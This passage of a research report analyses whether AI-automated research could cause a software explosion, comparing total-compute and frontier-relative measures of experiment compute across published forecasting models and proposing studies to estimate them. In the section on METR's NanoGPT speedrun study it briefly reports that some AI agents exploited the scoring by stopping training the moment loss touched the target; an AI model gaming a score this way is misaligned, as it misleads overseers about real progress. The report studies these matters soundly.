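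They arrive at an r of 1.2 in several steps. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raise this to 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because post-training adds further gains. They then lower it to 3, because compute for experiments will no longer be growing. They keep this cut small partly because rising compute hasn't increased the number of experiments as large as a leading model's training run. That argument measures compute relative to the largest training run, although the model's equations use total compute. Finally, they reduce r to 1.7 to account for hardware of a fixed scale, and then to 1.2 to account for returns that worsen over time.

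We did our own calculation, using their equations, of what the cut from 4 should have been under each measure. With α at 0.5, we divide the 4 by 1 + n, where n is the past growth rate of the compute input divided by that of labor. Under the total-compute measure, if compute grew only as fast as the number of researchers, n is 1 and the 4 becomes 2. Under the frontier-relative measure, if the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant, n is 0 and the 4 doesn't change. After the remaining adjustments, r is about 0.8 under the total-compute measure and 1.6 under the frontier-relative one. Total compute actually grew faster than the number of researchers, so the 0.8 should be even lower.

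With r at 0.8, progress would jump when AI took over the research and then slow down, while at 1.6 it would keep accelerating until software approached its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden's published result, a roughly 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, comes from a range of r centered between these two values.

The result also depends on the size of the initial jump. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labor by 900. They assume this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. If σ were 0.5 and the inputs had equal weights, the speedup could not exceed 2, the lowest value they consider.

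### Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut

Ho and Whitfill include both inputs in the historical estimate. Using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, they take compute to have grown about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. In logarithms, these growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. They set compute's weight at two thirds, the middle of their range for its share of research spending. The returns to research are then

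r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Because their function is Cobb–Douglas and compute for experiments stays fixed, they then multiply r by one minus compute's weight, or one third, which gives 0.32. They make the same adjustment to their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which were based on counts of published papers. This lowers all three central estimates from above 1 to below 1.

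This is probably the simplest numerical case against a software explosion, but it doesn't rule one out. Chan and colleagues report intervals for r that reach 3.2, and a third of that is still slightly above 1. On the other hand, Ho and Whitfill measure compute growth by OpenAI's spending. A dollar buys more computation each year, so compute probably grew more than 3.7-fold, which would make the true r lower than 0.96.

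They use total compute in their calculation and mention compute relative to the largest training run only in a footnote. This reference's own calculation for the second measure assumes that OpenAI's largest run grew as fast as its total compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments would then have stayed constant, and only labor would have added to research effort. That gives an r of 1.1 / (0.33 · 0.85), or 3.9. A third of that is 1.3, so changing the measure changes the forecast from no explosion to an explosion.

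A skeptic who prefers the frontier-relative measure would expect the opposite result. This result occurs because the calculation still uses a σ of 1. If laboratories made all that progress without running any more useful experiments, their researchers must have been very productive, and with a σ of 1 more researchers would always help. But Whitfill and Wu's σ for the frontier-relative measure is near zero, and at that value no r is high enough. Anyone who changes the measure in a published model therefore has to re-estimate σ too.

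### The AI Futures Model and its November update

The AI Futures Model calculates how many experiments a company can get through, which it calls experiment throughput:

X = [α · C^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, to allow for diminishing returns, and L is coding labor, similarly adjusted for too many programmers working at once. The median ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87, so labor and compute are weak complements. With equal weights, unlimited coding labor could raise throughput almost 90-fold. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is a separate variable, so AI with better judgment can speed up progress even when throughput is at its ceiling.

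The AI Futures Model's formula doesn't include the size of the largest training run, so it uses a version of the total-compute measure. However, the power of 0.65 can make the compute input grow at the same rate as a frontier exponent (δ) of 0.35 would. If the largest run is a constant share of all compute, dividing compute by K_tra^0.35 gives a quantity proportional to compute to the power 0.65. The two versions differ when the largest run grows and research compute doesn't. The number of useful experiments the laboratory can run then falls with a δ of 0.35 but stays the same in the AI Futures Model.

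*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. The group originally used the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. They now also extrapolate from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they prefer the last method. None of these methods requires a count of experiments, so the choice of measure matters less for forecasting when coding will be automated than for forecasting how fast research goes afterward.

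METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simplified version of the same model, with deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, which assume that compute keeps growing at current rates, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. A reader who prefers the frontier-relative measure should expect a smaller increase, because under that measure the added compute would not allow more useful experiments as long as the largest training run grew at the same rate.

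In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Unless developers deliberately slow down, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI systems in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They shortened their forecasts because METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, though METR's range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

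This evidence is an observed speed-up, so it already includes the effect of any shortage of experiments. It is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, but it doesn't distinguish well between the other possibilities. With equal weights and a pace of progress proportional to research effort, AI would have had to multiply Anthropic's research labor by about 2.6 if σ is 2, or by 5.7 if σ is 0.5, and either seems possible.

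However, any further speed-up would depend heavily on σ. With a σ of 0.5, the speed-up could never exceed 2, so Anthropic would already have most of the benefit it could get from AI labor. With a σ of 2, there would be no limit. The AI Futures Model's σ of 0.87 allows a large further increase, and the group's forecast for 2027 depends on that being roughly right.

### A model of the whole economy

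Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth weighs technological and economic feedback loops against diminishing returns. It doesn't include the size of training runs, so the choice between the two measures is implicit.

They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This only partly answers the compute objection, because a laboratory could automate every task its researchers do and still have too few chips to test ideas at close to the scale of its largest training run. It would then depend on economic growth to pay for more chips.

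### Fifteen percent per capability point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in human labor or compute. Their condition is

r · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1

The first term is the returns to research. The second, ε_RC, is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third, ε_CA, is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Capability here is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this scale ε_CA is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

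Since their r is 1, ε_RC must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, and even 9 percent is well short of 15 percent. They add that 9 percent is an average and that the gain per point has probably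 been rising.

The measure of compute affects the forecast through r. The forecast bases the growth of experimental compute on the growth in the total number of AI chips, without dividing by the largest training run, so it uses total experiment compute.

The next table, calculated for this reference, shows how the threshold changes under the frontier-relative measure. The calculation keeps Cunningham and colleagues' value of 6.5 and their threefold yearly growth in efficiency, staff and compute. It also assumes that compute makes up half of research spending, a share they didn't need to know because all their inputs grew at the same rate. The last row uses 4.5-fold growth in the largest run, the middle of the four- to fivefold range they report for training compute.

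| Measure | Yearly growth in research effort | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, as published | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| Frontier-relative, largest run grows 3-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 2 | 7.7% |
| Frontier-relative, largest run grows 4.5-fold a year | 1.4-fold | 3.2 | 4.9% |

Under the total-compute measure, the threshold stays at 15 percent even if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, because at these growth rates the lower r exactly offsets the extra experiments.

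The estimate of 9 percent is above both frontier-relative thresholds, but it doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the engineers were reporting their own productivity and labor is only one input to research. If labor and compute have equal weights and σ is 1, making labor four times as productive only doubles research effort, which is an increase of 4.3 percent per point. With a σ of 0.5, the increase is 2.9 percent per point. Both figures are below every threshold in the table, so Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion holds under either measure. The margin is much smaller under the frontier-relative measure, where 4.3 percent is just below the lowest threshold.

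The frontier-relative measure implies that past researchers achieved more with less, so it makes acceleration easier to start. But it also makes acceleration harder to sustain if labor and frontier-sized experiments are complements, because each gain in capability would then add less to research effort than the one before. ε_RC would eventually fall below any threshold, so a laboratory could pass Cunningham and colleagues' test one year and fail it the next, even if its chips hadn't changed.

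## Designing a study that could tell the measures apart

Suppose a laboratory keeps the same researchers and the same research compute while its largest training run grows tenfold. Its algorithms should improve as fast as before if total compute is the right measure, but more slowly if the frontier-relative measure is right, because the laboratory could then run only a tenth as many useful experiments. The table shows the remaining research effort as a share of its earlier level, assuming labor and compute start with equal weights.

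| σ | δ = 0 (total compute) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 (frontier-relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 48% | 18% |
| 1 | 100% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 100% | 61% | 43% |

The two measures' predictions differ in every row, so the test works even if nobody knows σ. However, the size of the fall doesn't determine δ, because a fall to a little under half could mean a δ of 0.5 with complements or a δ of 1 with substitutes. A better way to find δ is to ask how much extra research compute would restore the old pace. The number of useful experiments is proportional to K_res/K_tra^δ, so if making up for a tenfold larger training run takes four times the research compute, δ is ln 4/ln 10, or about 0.6, whatever σ is.

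Researchers also have to measure progress at the size of the new largest run. A team that repeats its old small experiments will keep finding improvements to small models whichever measure is right, so the study has to test whether those improvements still help the larger model.

### Why past data can't answer the question

No lab is known to have held its staff and research compute fixed while scaling up its largest training run. As chips got cheaper, all three grew together. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute over time explains much of the variation in their data, and they had no separate record of research compute.

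The newest data have the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, as Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). In his illustrative model, progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms. After allowing for the added compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. His formula doesn't include the largest training run, so if that grew too, some of the extra compute may only have made each experiment bigger.

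### Randomizing compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues suggested randomizing both labor and experimental compute across teams, but warned that this would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu planned randomized trials to estimate σ.

If every team works toward the same flagship model, these trials can't separate the two measures, because doubling a team's compute doubles its useful experiments under both. The trials must also vary the size of the run that teams are preparing for, and three groups would be enough for this. A laboratory won't change its flagship for a study, but it can assign each team a smaller target run and ask it to reduce the compute that run needs to reach a given loss.

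| Group | Research compute per team | Size of target run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $750,000 | 10²¹ operations |
| Larger target | $750,000 | 10²² operations |
| Smaller budget | $75,000 | 10²¹ operations |

If the teams with the larger target do as well as the baseline teams, δ is 0. If they do only as well as the teams with the smaller budget, δ is 1, because making the target ten times bigger has then cost them as much as losing nine tenths of their compute. For results in between,

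δ ≈ ln(baseline gain / larger-target gain) / ln(baseline gain / smaller-budget gain)

For example, efficiency gains of 20, 14 and 12 percent for the three groups would imply a δ of about 0.7. The formula is exact when progress follows a power law in compute, as it does if σ is 1, and approximate otherwise.

Suppose each team has three researchers who work for three months and each cost $1 million a year. If a typical team's result differs from the average by a factor of two, 16 teams per group would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of progress. The 48 teams would cost $36 million in pay and about $25 million in compute. With a σ of 1, equal weights and a λ of 0.6, a δ of 1 would halve progress. A δ of 0.5 would reduce it by only 29 percent, and detecting that would take about four times as many teams.

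Even a trial of that size could give misleading results. Researchers at a leading laboratory already know a lot about what works in large models, so they may choose well without large tests, which would make δ look too low. The larger target may also offer more room for improvement if earlier researchers tuned the starting recipe on small models. Three months is probably too short for a team to reorganize its work around a smaller budget, so the trial could exaggerate how much compute matters.

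Cunningham and colleagues describe a much cheaper option, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change to reveal σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much better. The survey could also include a question about how much progress would slow if the next flagship were ten times bigger and nothing else changed. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who have prepared for several such jumps.

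### Using AI agents as the researchers

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest replacing the human researchers in the trial with AI agents. A laboratory can start any number of identical agents from the same point and give some of them ten times as much labor by letting them generate more text. Agents are also more relevant subjects than humans for a forecast about automated research.

METR has built much of what such a trial needs. In July 2026 it published a study of agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR started six AI models from a record of about 86 seconds and gave each a budget of up to $10,000 to cover both the cost of running the model and its experiments.

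METR aimed to measure each model's expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which human researchers would achieve more for the same money. It used interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record to put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster. Its $3,300 horizon would fall to $120 if the human cost were $1,000 for each 1 percent, and rise to $14,400 if it were $10,000.

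Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. Two leading human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Agents and people worked on the same problem with very different mixes of compute and labor, but this is only weak evidence that compute can replace labor. METR had given its agents continuous access to 32 chips and thought they used them inefficiently, so we can infer little from their mix about what the work required.

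We can't estimate δ from the study because the target never changed size. METR could estimate it by giving agents separate budgets for thinking and for experiments, and assigning them targets of different sizes. The three-group trial, with 16 runs per group at $10,000 a run, would cost $480,000.

The main difficulty would be measuring such small gains. METR reran the agents' solutions more than 40 times each to separate real improvements from noise, and two of the six models had found none. Starting from a slower recipe would leave more improvements to find, but when METR tried an older record, it found signs that the models had seen later solutions in their training data. A new, unpublished task would avoid this problem.

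Agents might also need larger tests than people do. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models. If agents mainly find adjustments that suit one model size, their δ would be higher than that of researchers who look for general principles. Some agents exploited the scoring, for instance by stopping training the moment the loss touched the target, so someone has to check that each gain is real.

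### Searching small and testing large

A more direct approach is to measure how large a test must be to pick the right ideas, and whether that size grows with the target run. Ho and Whitfill recommended experiments on how well algorithms carry over from small runs to large ones, and Cunningham and colleagues asked for efficiency estimates at several scales. The following design is original to this report. It uses two target runs, of 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations, to represent an older and a newer largest run.

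1. Agents or people search for improvements to a standard training recipe at five sizes: 10¹⁷, 3 × 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations. Each search gets 10²¹ operations in total, enough for 10,000 runs at the smallest size or 100 at the largest, and submits its eight best ideas.
2. The researchers run all 40 ideas and the original recipe ten times at each of those sizes and at 3 × 10¹⁹, varying settings such as the learning rate.
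3. They run each of the 41 recipes three times at 10²¹, using the settings that worked best in the smaller runs.
4. For each target, they look for the smallest test size that is good enough. A size passes if its five top-ranked ideas save at least 80 percent as much compute at the target as the five ideas that turn out to be best there.

Steps 2 and 3 take 2,583 runs. The whole study needs about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly $180,000 to $820,000 at the prices and chip utilization that Denain and Wu assumed. Most of that money pays for the 123 runs of 10²¹ operations each.

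Suppose tests of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations are just good enough for the smaller target. The result for the larger target, which is a hundred times bigger, then gives δ.

| Smallest good-enough test for the larger target | Implied δ | Tests that fit into one run at the larger target (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | about 3,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.5 | about 300 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.75 | 100 |
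| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | about 30 |

If even tests of 3 × 10¹⁹ weren't good enough, δ would be above 1. The researchers could also check which searches produced the best ideas for the larger target. If most came from the larger searches, both discovering and confirming improvements would depend on scale.

Each step in the table changes δ by 0.25, which is coarse for forecasting. If labor and compute are complements, moving δ from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the returns to research needed for an explosion from 1.3 to 2. Raising the larger target to 10²² would reduce each step to about 0.17 but make the study nearly ten times as expensive. The 80 percent threshold is arbitrary, so the researchers should report δ for several thresholds.

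Testing only published methods would make small runs look too reliable, because many of those methods are already known to work in large models. The design therefore begins with new searches, although people and agents will still draw on what they have read.

A larger concern is that 10²¹ operations is only about a three-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's final run. If small tests become misleading only above that scale, the study would miss it. Ho and Whitfill concede that checking an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford. The design also covers only pre-training, so reinforcement learning would need a separate study.

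### Reading the laboratories' records

Leading laboratories already have evidence from much larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on experimental compute by research area and over time, and to report separately the inference compute used for research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much compute limits their research.

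Anthropic has started to publish figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the results for one week, when safety work used about 6 percent of R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12 percent. These categories describe what the compute was for, but to estimate δ we would also need to know how big the experiments were.

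*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log that would supply that. Companies would record every workload's chip-hours, its type and the model involved, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. An analyst could also use the log to identify the experiments behind each change to a flagship model's recipe and compare their growth with the flagship's. If the largest run grew tenfold and these experiments grew threefold, δ would be about 0.5.

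The analysis would take little work once the log existed, but it would show the size of the experiments researchers chose to run, which may be larger than they needed. OpenAI's records from 2025, when its R&D compute grew but its flagship run shrank, would help show how researchers choose that size. If they make experiments as big as their compute budget allows, the typical experiment should have grown that year. If they match experiment size to the flagship run, they should have run more experiments but no bigger ones.

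Laboratories could learn more by also recording how much compute researchers expect each change to save in the full run, and comparing that forecast with the actual saving. If forecasts stay accurate while tests shrink relative to the flagship, δ is probably well below 1. If they stay accurate only when tests grow in proportion to it, δ is close to 1. Measuring a whole laboratory's pace of progress would be far less precise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

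Outsiders would also need permission to publish what they found. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic now plans to host independent evaluators with access to internal systems and data. They might find δ easier to publish than most of what they see, because a ratio of two growth rates doesn't reveal the size of any training run or what the experiments tested.
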